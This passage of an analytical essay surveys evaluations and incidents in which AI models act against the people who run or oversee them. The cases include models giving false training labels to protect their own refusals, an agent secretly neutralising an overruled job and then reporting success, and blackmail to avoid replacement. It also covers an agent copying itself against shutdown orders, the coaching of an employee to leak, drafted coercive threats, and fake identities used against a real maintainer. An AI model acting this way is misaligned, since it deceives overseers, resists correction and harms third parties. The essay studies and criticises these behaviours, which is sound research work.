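Most of the reasoning that Lynch and colleagues quote is about protecting refusals that many people would approve of. Sonnet 4.6, for example, objected that the correct label would push future models to help surveil political dissidents. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 was more concerned with itself and treated the label as a way to train its own future versions. Whatever the motive, the labels would have misled a developer who relied on them to find out what the model had done.

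Some wrong labels came from a vague question. When the prompt did not say how the labels would be used, the models tended to argue that refusing counted as following some higher instruction. So Lynch and colleagues wrote a stricter definition, under which any refusal or delay was "non-compliant", regardless of the reason. With this definition, when transcripts labelled "non-compliant" were to be used as bad examples, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. However, it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. Refusals are inconvenient, but they are easier for the developer to notice than wrong labels, which look like any other label. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls.

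The researchers also went back to the looser definition and let the models answer "decline to label". The Claude models mostly declined and never gave the correct label, but Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 4.4% of calls, Opus 4.8 in 16.7% and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. These rates fell to 3.3% or less when "compliant" transcripts would become the bad examples instead. The remaining wrong labels are the hardest to excuse, because the models could have declined.

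Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the original test. When the correct label would train the refusals away, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong label 1.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.1%, DeepSeek V4 12.2% and Kimi K2.6 14.4%, compared with 62.2% to 85.6% for five Claude models. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they picked transcripts on topics that Claude models tend to care about and did not look as hard for topics that might affect the others.

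### Work that an agent secretly undid

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the fewest wrong labels, did worst in another of the study's scenarios, where it ran experiments for a fictional research team that planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The message history showed that Gemini had objected twice and that the project lead, Maya, had overruled it. In the main transcript, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it. It secretly altered the job to have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. When Maya asked directly about the run before releasing the model, Gemini admitted what it had done.

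Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action in one of 20 runs, and ten other models hid none in a total of 200 runs. Many of those models did interfere but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs. A board would probably find it easier to deal with an adviser that openly blocked its decision than with one that falsely reported carrying it out.

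The researchers had developed this scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and adjusting it to find a situation in which a model would misbehave. The rate of 11 in 20 is therefore not an estimate of how often Gemini does this in ordinary work. In the routine technical tasks of *SysAdmin*, models rarely sought power.

A company might use a second AI system to check the first. Lynch and colleagues tested this by having an AI auditor run a simulated conversation with another model, write a report and label the result. When a "non-compliant" label would lead the developer to train the other model to stop refusing, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. When the consequences were reversed, none of the three gave a wrong label in 30 runs. One of Opus 4.6's reports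 described the refusal accurately but still ended with the wrong label, an error that someone could have caught by reading the whole report but not by only counting labels.

If an agent sabotages a task it objects to, a checker with the same values may decide not to report the sabotage. Lynch and colleagues raise this possibility, though they found sabotage and failure to report in separate experiments and in different models.

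### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In 2025 Anthropic published a better-known experiment, in which a model threatens an executive without being told to. The model plays "Alex", an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. It has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global strategy and that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that favours the new strategy. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair.

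The researchers tested 16 models from several developers.

| Share of runs with blackmail | Models |
|---|---|
| 95–96% | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 79–87% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.6, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta |
| 51–67% | Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.5 Preview |
| 9–15% | Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B |
| 0% | Llama 4 Maverick |

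A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%. No model misbehaved in the study's control condition, where the emails made clear that nobody would replace the model and the company's plans did not conflict with its goal. Some models misbehaved when they were threatened with replacement, even though their goals matched the company's. Some also misbehaved when their goals conflicted with the company's but they faced no threat.

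The models often worked out what a message would lead Kyle to do, which supports the second premise. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options, including doing nothing and asking Kyle to talk, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. It then sent him a veiled threat that it could deny making.

But Anthropic had deliberately removed the model's other options. The emails implied that staff had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach. The 96% figure therefore describes what a model did when a threat seemed to be the only way to preserve its goal. Anthropic reports that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them. The freight company's adviser would have milder options, such as telling the board why it thinks the change is a mistake.

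### What later training changed

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Claude 4 models behaved this way mainly because of a gap in their safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and had hardly covered models that act on their own with software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines, and in effect treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

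If so, the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first appears. A model imitating a fictional machine that fights for survival need not have reasoned that survival would serve its goal, although the models often wrote that it would. The distinction would make no difference to Kyle, but it matters to a forecaster because a habit learned from stories should be easier to train away than a conclusion that any capable planner would reach.

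The training results fit the more hopeful reading. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why resisting was right, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best earlier dataset and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

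Claude Opus 4.5, released after Anthropic changed its training in these ways, scored 0% on the tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result covers only the scenarios they tried. A model can also score zero because it has recognised the test. According to Lynch and colleagues, when researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the rates of 2025. Sonnet 4.5 is a special case because Anthropic had trained it, unlike Opus 4.5, directly on scenarios resembling the test.

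Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a figure that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, researchers found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The share was 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, so it is hard to know how much to discount the model's good results.

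### After the chief executive said no

One scenario in Lynch and colleagues' study is closer to the freight company example, because a chief executive overrules the AI system and it keeps trying to change the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 played "Atlas", an assistant to a safety team in a fictional version of Anthropic. The company was about to announce that its new model could withstand a certain kind of attack, but Atlas found an older test in which the same model had failed against an attack a tenth as long.

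Atlas raised the matter with the employee responsible, then with the team leader and finally with the company's leadership. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had seen the evidence and would go ahead. Atlas accepted that the decision was his.

The company then released the model, the employee responsible for the test resigned, and the folder with the older result disappeared. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its private reasoning, it listed the people who might still act and noted that Jenny, a junior researcher, was frightened but possibly willing. It sent her the evidence and told her that the files might soon be gone and that other companies were praising the misleading result. It also listed ways a person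 could pass the information on. When she decided to post a question in a channel that outside researchers read, Atlas helped her word it to look routine. The outside researchers then asked Anthropic to repeat the test.

Atlas influenced one person over several steps, and chose her because she could do what it could not. Several details count in Atlas's favour. Its concern was well founded. Jenny contacted it several times without prompting and examined the files herself. Atlas warned her that she could lose her job, and told her it was not asking her to become a whistleblower. Its private reasoning showed moral conflict, and Lynch and colleagues did not find calculated manipulation in it. They object that Atlas tried to send confidential information outside the company after its leaders had told it to stop, and then equipped an employee to do so.

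The scenario's design also pushed in this direction. Atlas's instructions were to do the right thing "even when it's hard", and the story began with two cases in which raising a concern had worked and earned praise from colleagues. The researchers had written the scenario in detail, though no character in it suggested going outside the company. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He also argued that Anthropic has an incentive to portray language models as dangerous and itself as the company best placed to make them safe.

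The incentive is real, but it does not explain results that make Anthropic's own models look worse than its competitors', as the labelling experiment did. The criticism of the design is more damaging, because the evidence of coaching comes from a few transcripts. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably count coaching automatically, so they counted the runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company. This happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models, and three of the nine came from Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5, which had coached Jenny, did not do it in any of its 20 runs.

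Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, and 1 in 20 with a rate from about 1% to 24%. A system that briefs thousands of boards could cause many incidents even at a rate so low that 20 runs would probably show none.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to their subjects too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same risks in the AI research.

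The coaching case is vulnerable to this criticism because it is an anecdote, and "coaching" is a human description of a series of messages that each look reasonable. The blackmail study is less vulnerable because it had a control condition and many runs, although its term "insider threats" may suggest more settled motives than a model has. The labelling experiment is the least vulnerable. The model's labels changed when only their stated use was changed, and that result doesn't depend on a theory of what the model wanted.

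### A threat to win a board vote

Another transcript from Lynch and colleagues does involve a vote by a company's directors, but a person was in charge. A user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help persuade a fellow board member, Raj, to support her on the finance chief's pay. Gemini first wrote a reasonable briefing for the meeting. She then asked for confidential material about Raj, and Gemini found a personnel note about an inquiry into his undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. The note included an instruction that nobody mention it in discussions about governance.

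Gemini told the user that she now had "immense leverage" and drafted a message for her to send if persuasion failed. It explained that anyone else would read the message as an ordinary remark about teamwork, but Raj would recognise the threat. This is coercion as Carroll and colleagues use the term, and the other directors would find it hard to detect.

The case shows that a model may supply both the means and the concealment without having an aim of its own. Lynch and colleagues found it by searching for scenarios of this kind, and they do not report how often it occurs. The model could easily have refused. It knew the note was restricted because it had read the restriction before using the note.

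Models can also fail in the opposite way, by acting against the person who runs the company. In another scenario, a founder who was closing his start-up had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. In some runs, GPT-5.5 altered the records for him. In at least one, it discovered the evidence partway through and passed it to the company's lawyer. The founder told it to stop, but it later warned investors from his laptop. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also contacted the victims in some runs. Such warnings could easily lead to a founder losing control of a company, but judging by the transcripts, the models seem to have been trying to protect the investors rather than choose who should be in charge.

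### Two software maintainers

Both real incidents involved maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and propose changes to. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, so an AI agent may need a maintainer's agreement, just as it may need the agreement of a director with a deciding vote.

In the first incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions to act for its user. How much the model is to blame for the attack depends on the personality its user gave it, since a model told to be combative may only have been following instructions.

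Lynch and colleagues built a simulation based on this incident. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a similar agent, whose operator asked it to finish its work and shut down. The agent had instructions to comply, but it first copied its memory to a public site. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it did so but secretly made another. The model resisted shutdown even though the scenario had no emails about affairs and no replacement with opposite goals, but one simulated run is little evidence of how common this is.

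The second incident is much better documented. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' protections against misuse, as is normal for such tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

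In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It researched the people who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model changed its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

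Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). That rate is high, but the conditions were unusual because some prompts contained a mistake that ruled out the intended solution. The model may therefore have had no legitimate way to succeed. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that the model also acted this way in some runs where it had what it needed.

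Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. This is the strongest evidence for the second premise from outside a simulation. The model wrote to the maintainer only to influence his decision, and it adapted its messages when he resisted. The case does not support the third premise in the same way, since the model had no evident aim beyond solving the puzzle. It treated a person as an obstacle to an assigned task, and an AI adviser told to raise profits could treat a chief executive the same way.

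It is harder to establish what the model believed. On 23 October both institutions published further analyses. In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though less often.

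Anthropic had reached a related view in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to "motivated reasoning", in which models interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It also blames a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. To study where that willingness might come from, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. The ordinary models tested in the same simulations did not go as far.

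These findings weaken the common defence that AI models misbehave only because they know they are in a test. In the blackmail study, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. Mythos 5 used the same belief to justify going ahead, and was wrong about the people it targeted. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. An AI adviser in a company could make a similar error if it decided that an unusual instruction from the board must be a test.

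Newer Claude models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic reran the scenario, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if training caused it, but it may not if the models have only become better at recognising tests.

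The incident also gives some evidence on the fifth premise. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but by then a model had been contacting strangers for up to three days under one of the world's most safety-conscious testing organisations. AISI admits that nobody was watching the test as it ran, and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse. The monitoring detected the unusual traffic rather than the deception, and a slanted briefing would produce no unusual traffic, because advisers are supposed to send briefings.

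### Whether any model has tried to change a leader

None of these cases shows an AI system planning a leadership change for its own ends, and no such case appears to be on record. Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the most widely cited test of whether models act against executives, was designed to discourage the model from trying to get the executive replaced, which is the behaviour that the third premise predicts. The emails in the scenario implied that those next in line for the executive Kyle's job shared his views, so getting him fired would help the model less than threatening him.

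A few cases come close to an AI trying to change an institution's leaders. Claude Opus 4 threatened to send the board evidence of an affair by Kyle, an executive, which might have ended his career, but it asked only that he cancel the shutdown. An experimental model trained on ethical advice considered telling the company's leaders about the affair because this might damage Kyle's credibility and cause delays. It rejected the idea as using gossip that had no legitimate connection to the decision. A Claude agent that Anthropic let run a real office shop once announced that an AI agent had been elected the shop's actual chief executive, and its overseers had to take back control. Lynch and colleagues list this with other bizarre behaviour, such as the agent's claim to be a human in a blue blazer, so it looks more like confusion than a plan.

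The absence of cases is better evidence against crude attempts than against subtle ones, because a reader can find a threat in a transcript, but a briefing that opens with the late deliveries looks like ordinary work. To detect subtle steering, researchers need to compare many briefings written under conditions that differ only in what the adviser stands to gain, as the labelling experiment did with its three prompts.

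Researchers could adapt the blackmail scenario to test for slanted briefings by varying whether the emails say that Kyle's likely successor would keep Alex. They would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in slanted briefings from 10% to 20%.

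## Steering for a person, and steering that nobody intends

It would take hundreds of runs to find out whether a model slants its briefings for its own benefit. Even if it does not, the operations chief has her own motive to slant them and can ask the system to help her. Members can also lose control of their institutions without anyone intending it.

### What AI could do for someone who wants power

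Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes three developments that would help a small group take over a state. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly work for another person. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the best AI for political strategy, persuasion and hacking.

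Loyal AI workers would matter because rulers have always needed other people, such as clerks and police officers, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. In the terms of selectorate theory, replacing these people with AI shrinks the winning coalition, so the leader has fewer supporters to keep happy.

A president could do much of this without using force. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on the office one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which he describes as a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century and an authoritarian country by 2020. AI could speed this up in ways that look routine. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI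 labour, a tax office could lawfully audit every donor to the opposition. A leader with exclusive access to skilled AI strategists could also search the constitution for gaps and choose steps that each have an innocent explanation.

Davidson is less sure that strategic skill would be enough by itself. He expects AI to become good at political planning later than at coding or mathematics, because politics gives a model little clear feedback to learn from. A leader with exclusive access to a brilliant strategist would probably use it mainly to get loyal systems into the government and the army. If those systems were already in place, the leader might not need the strategist, since the plan would be obvious. Foresight, the first premise, therefore matters less to a president with an obedient workforce than to the operations chief, who still has to win the votes of nine directors and cannot replace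 them with software.

### A false forecast that comes true

One of Forethought's imagined coups depends almost entirely on a forecast. Most of a country's officers take advice from the same AI system because it is better than its competitors. Plotters hack the system, which then tells every officer at once that the army supports the coup and that the coup has already succeeded.

Davidson explains why this might work with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Officers do not want to fight each other, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters have traditionally created that expectation by seizing a radio station. They can also call the generals together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

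Suppose an army has 100 officers. Ten will join the coup whatever happens, 30 will never join, and the other 60 will join if they expect more than half of all officers to do so. If everyone expects 10 officers to join, 10 will, and if everyone expects 70, then 70 will. Both forecasts are self-consistent, like the forecasts of a bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues described, and the hacked adviser only has to announce that 70 will join. But if just 30 of the 60 undecided officers use that adviser, only 40 officers will join and the forecast will fail. The adviser has to convince more than 40 of the 60, so it matters whether an army relies on one AI system or several.

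### How this differs from an AI takeover

A system with a hidden loyalty to a person would behave much like one with a hidden aim of its own until it acted. Both would have to pass safety tests, gain people's trust and wait. Davidson expects hidden loyalties to become possible first. A model scheming for itself has to work out alone how to pass tests it has never seen, while a company's leader could have a large team of AI systems train a model to pass them.

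Progress in alignment would do less to prevent a coup than to prevent an AI takeover, because a coup would depend on a person's motives rather than the AI system's own. It might even make a coup more tempting, because a president would take less of a risk in giving control of an army to AI systems known to be aligned.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, hoped that this fear would also deter company leaders. Someone who can give a model a secret loyalty has to wonder whether it already has a different one, and even a 5% chance of that might put off someone with a comfortable life. Davidson answered that companies already release models despite such risks. He conceded that a plotter would want to spread the system faster than competitors spread theirs, which would be frightening with a model the plotter didn't fully trust.

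Company leaders who made an AI system loyal to themselves would also have to hide that loyalty for years, and a new testing method could expose it if anyone had kept a copy of the model. Presidents may avoid this technical problem because they can argue openly that government systems ought to obey the president.

### The power behind the president

In a fictional scenario that draws on Forethought's report, a company leader solves this problem. In 2027 the chief executive of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request. He pretends to investigate spies and gets a few employees to give him the access he needs. Copies of the model then retrain the company's AI systems to serve him, and each generation of systems passes this loyalty on to the next.

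The government then creates an oversight committee on which the chief executive has only one vote. Some members consider seizing more power for themselves, but the AI system exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it. It soon advises nearly every ambitious person in the country. It gives the chief executive and his allies slightly better advice than everyone else, sabotages his rivals at important moments and promotes favourable stories about him on social media. One of his allies wins the presidential election in 2028 and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until the president is a figurehead.

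The chief executive never needs to become president, but the scenario includes a way he could. The vice president resigns over a scandal that the AI system has found or invented. The president, who also takes advice from the system, nominates the chief executive as the replacement and then has to leave office too. Gerald Ford became president in 1974 after a vice president and then a president resigned. Congress has to confirm a new vice president, so the plan would depend on a few hundred votes there instead of millions in an election.

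The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what goals a system has. Its author admits these assumptions are in tension. It also assumes that one company is well ahead of the others. Members of the team behind it put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems don't seize power for themselves.

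One critic doubted that subtle manipulation could raise the chief executive's odds of ruling more than about tenfold, unless the system were vastly better than people at politics. A chief executive who started with a 1 in 10,000 chance would then still have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Many other people are also pushing hard for power and would probably notice a large shift against them. The critic did not think that TikTok could have put a candidate friendly to China's Communist Party in power by adjusting what people saw.

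Defenders replied that the system would be millions of coordinated copies rather than a single adviser, and that they would know what every important person wanted, so the skill of the best human politicians might be enough. The critic accepted that the plan would probably work if the system had the vastly superhuman skill that the scenario supposes. Another reader thought the story lacked a mechanism, because there was evidence that media can nudge large groups but much less evidence that a system can get particular people to do particular things. The experiments with petitions have since provided some evidence that it can.

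Even if the critic's limit is right, it protects a country much better than it protects a company, because subtle steering is most dangerous when the contest is already close. The freight company's chief executive began with a 25% chance of removal, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by ten gives a 77% chance, and the adviser needed to multiply them by only about two and a half to reach 45%.

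### A fake video and a captured president

People used AI in real contests for power in 2026, but their methods were much cruder than the scenario's. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, researchers tied it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz before the 2024 election.

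By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to users, when there was still little reliable reporting to contradict it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. The people who made the video wanted to damage a candidate, but Google and Microsoft did not, and both had announced safeguards for the election a month earlier. It is not clear that Storm-1516 was trying to reach the chatbots. This is a small case of steering by a person that led to an effect which anyone involved may not have planned, although the number of views does not show whether the video changed any votes.

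Press reports also connect two AI systems with the American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) relays a TIME magazine report that President Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, including about how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) adds that this happened at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025, and that Grok described Maduro as a deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The account depends on one unnamed official who was there.

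If the account is accurate, an AI system gave the person deciding whether to remove a leader a forecast of what would happen if he did. Grok's forecast may not have affected the decision. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and crediting or blaming the forecast would require some reason to think a gloomier answer would have stopped him. There is also no evidence that Grok chose its answer for its effect.

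People did celebrate in the streets, and officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. But Maduro's unpopularity was well known, so the question was fairly easy and the right answer was weak evidence of skill. A leader who trusts an adviser more after an easy success may rely on it too much when the question is hard. Forecasting who would govern Venezuela next, and for how long, would have been harder. Power passed to Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president.

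The other system, Anthropic's Claude, seems to have helped with the operation itself. In February 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did, though the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

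Later reports add little. Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, cites a White House correspondent's statement that an appeals court ruling in September confirmed Claude's involvement. The case was about a separate dispute, in which the Department of War excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The judges upheld the exclusion two to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

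If Claude only sorted images or summarised intelligence, it may have affected how well the raid went without affecting whether Trump ordered it. But an estimate that a raid will probably succeed can make a president more willing to order one, even if the analyst who made the estimate has no view on whether the raid should happen.

### When helping someone win is legitimate

Much of the help AI can give ambitious people is unobjectionable. Candidates hire strategists, and boards have a duty to plan for their chief executive's departure. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse is hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. Checking whether each step is legal is not enough, because an executive coup can consist largely of legal steps. It is more useful to ask whether the process is fair, whether the winner will remain accountable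 and whether the help could continue if it were disclosed.

A process is fair here if the people entitled to choose the leader still make the choice and rivals can compete by similar means. Using an AI system to prepare a candidate for a debate is clearly fair. Using a government system to search tax records for the opposition's weaknesses is unfair, because the opposition has no such records. The operations chief can fairly ask the freight company's adviser how to answer two directors' worries about her, as long as the chief executive can ask for the same kind of help. This becomes unfair if the adviser uses the directors' private emails for her alone.

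Accountability depends on what happens after the leader wins. A succession plan passes this test if the directors could dismiss the new chief executive as easily as the old one, but not if it also gives her control over who sits on the board. A president who openly demands loyal AI systems would fail this test but could pass one that considered only openness.

Openness is the hardest of these standards to apply. Someone independent should be able to see what the user asked and what the system answered, and the help should be able to work even if the people it is meant to influence know about it. Requiring everyone to know about the help while it is happening would be too strict, because boards have good reasons to keep succession plans confidential. The operations chief would pass if an independent director could read her exchanges with the adviser. The veiled threat that Gemini drafted for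 Raj would fail, because it depended on other directors not recognising it.

By these standards, even the removal of an autocrat can be unfair. Venezuelans had no say in the American operation against Maduro, so it was not a fair process, however many of them celebrated. Its supporters can reply that Maduro had already closed off the fair ways of removing him.

### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over institutions even if no person or AI system tried to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI systems did most of that work and produced most of the wealth, governments would have less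 reason to care what citizens wanted. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

Each step towards this could be a sensible decision. A ministry might let an AI system draft regulations because the system works faster than its staff. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. In time, politicians might still make the formal decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Replacing a minister would then do little to change policy, and replacing the AI system that advises the minister would do more.

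The choice of leaders could drift in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that when AI systems create and select cultural works, they may favour whatever is easiest for AI to understand and pass on. Suppose, similarly, that thousands of boards use one model to draw up shortlists of possible chief executives, and it slightly favours candidates whose writing style is easy for it to summarise. If half of all equally good candidates write this way but get 55% of the jobs, no single board would notice. Someone would need data on about 780 appointments to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company would have chosen this outcome, and the model need not have any aim that such leaders would serve.

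Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the change may not be enough to stop it, because a country or company that holds back could lose out to those that don't. Economic growth could also keep people from noticing for a long time, since they might be getting richer while their influence declined. This is plausible for the shortlists, which do no visible harm to any one board, but less convincing for changes that put people out of work, because those people can still vote and have a strong reason to.

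Another objection is that institutions restrain each other, as when governments regulate companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this can move the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens are protected from the companies but depend on the government, which no longer depends on them. The comparison with oil states only partly supports this argument, though. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments also try hard to please pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Voters can evidently keep some influence without economic leverage, at least where democratic institutions are already strong.

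A sceptic might add that these AI systems would all have owners. If the owners kept control of them, power would pass to a small group of people, which is closer to Forethought's concern than to a world that nobody controls. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power this way, but think the systems might work too fast and on too large a scale for even their owners to oversee.

Good AI advisers could also help prevent the drift. A board could ask its adviser how handing over a decision would affect the directors' influence in five years, and a system that forecast well and served the board would tell them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that aligning each system with its user is not enough, because every system could do what it was asked while society moved in a direction nobody wanted. The board's competitors might get the same warning and ignore it. But advisers that gave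 many institutions the same accurate warning would at least make it easier for those institutions to agree on limits.

The argument is also hard to test, because a slow loss of influence can look like ordinary modernisation. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this loss, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They also note that workers have received around 60% of American national income for more than a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would support their account of how people lose economic power, though it would not show that people had also lost control of their governments.

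## Safeguards in design, company rules, law and institutions

Tracking workers' share of income might show that people were losing influence, but it would not stop the loss. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed safeguards that are each meant to make at least one of the five premises false. The argument fails if any one of them is false, but most safeguards only weaken a premise.

### A predictor without goals

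Counterfactual oracles and joint scoring change how developers score forecasts. They are meant to make the second premise false, so that a system doesn't choose its outputs for their effects. The most ambitious design with this aim is the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which would explain and predict events without pursuing any goal. The paper's lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build one.

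Developers would first rewrite the training text so that the system learns from "someone claimed X" instead of from X. The system would then treat a memo demanding the chief executive's removal as evidence about its author, not as an example to imitate. Training would reward the system only for explaining a fixed collection of data, so nothing that happened after people read a forecast could affect its reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls such training consequence-invariant. It is meant to remove any reward for making the world more predictable, or for getting users to ask easier questions, another risk that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes.

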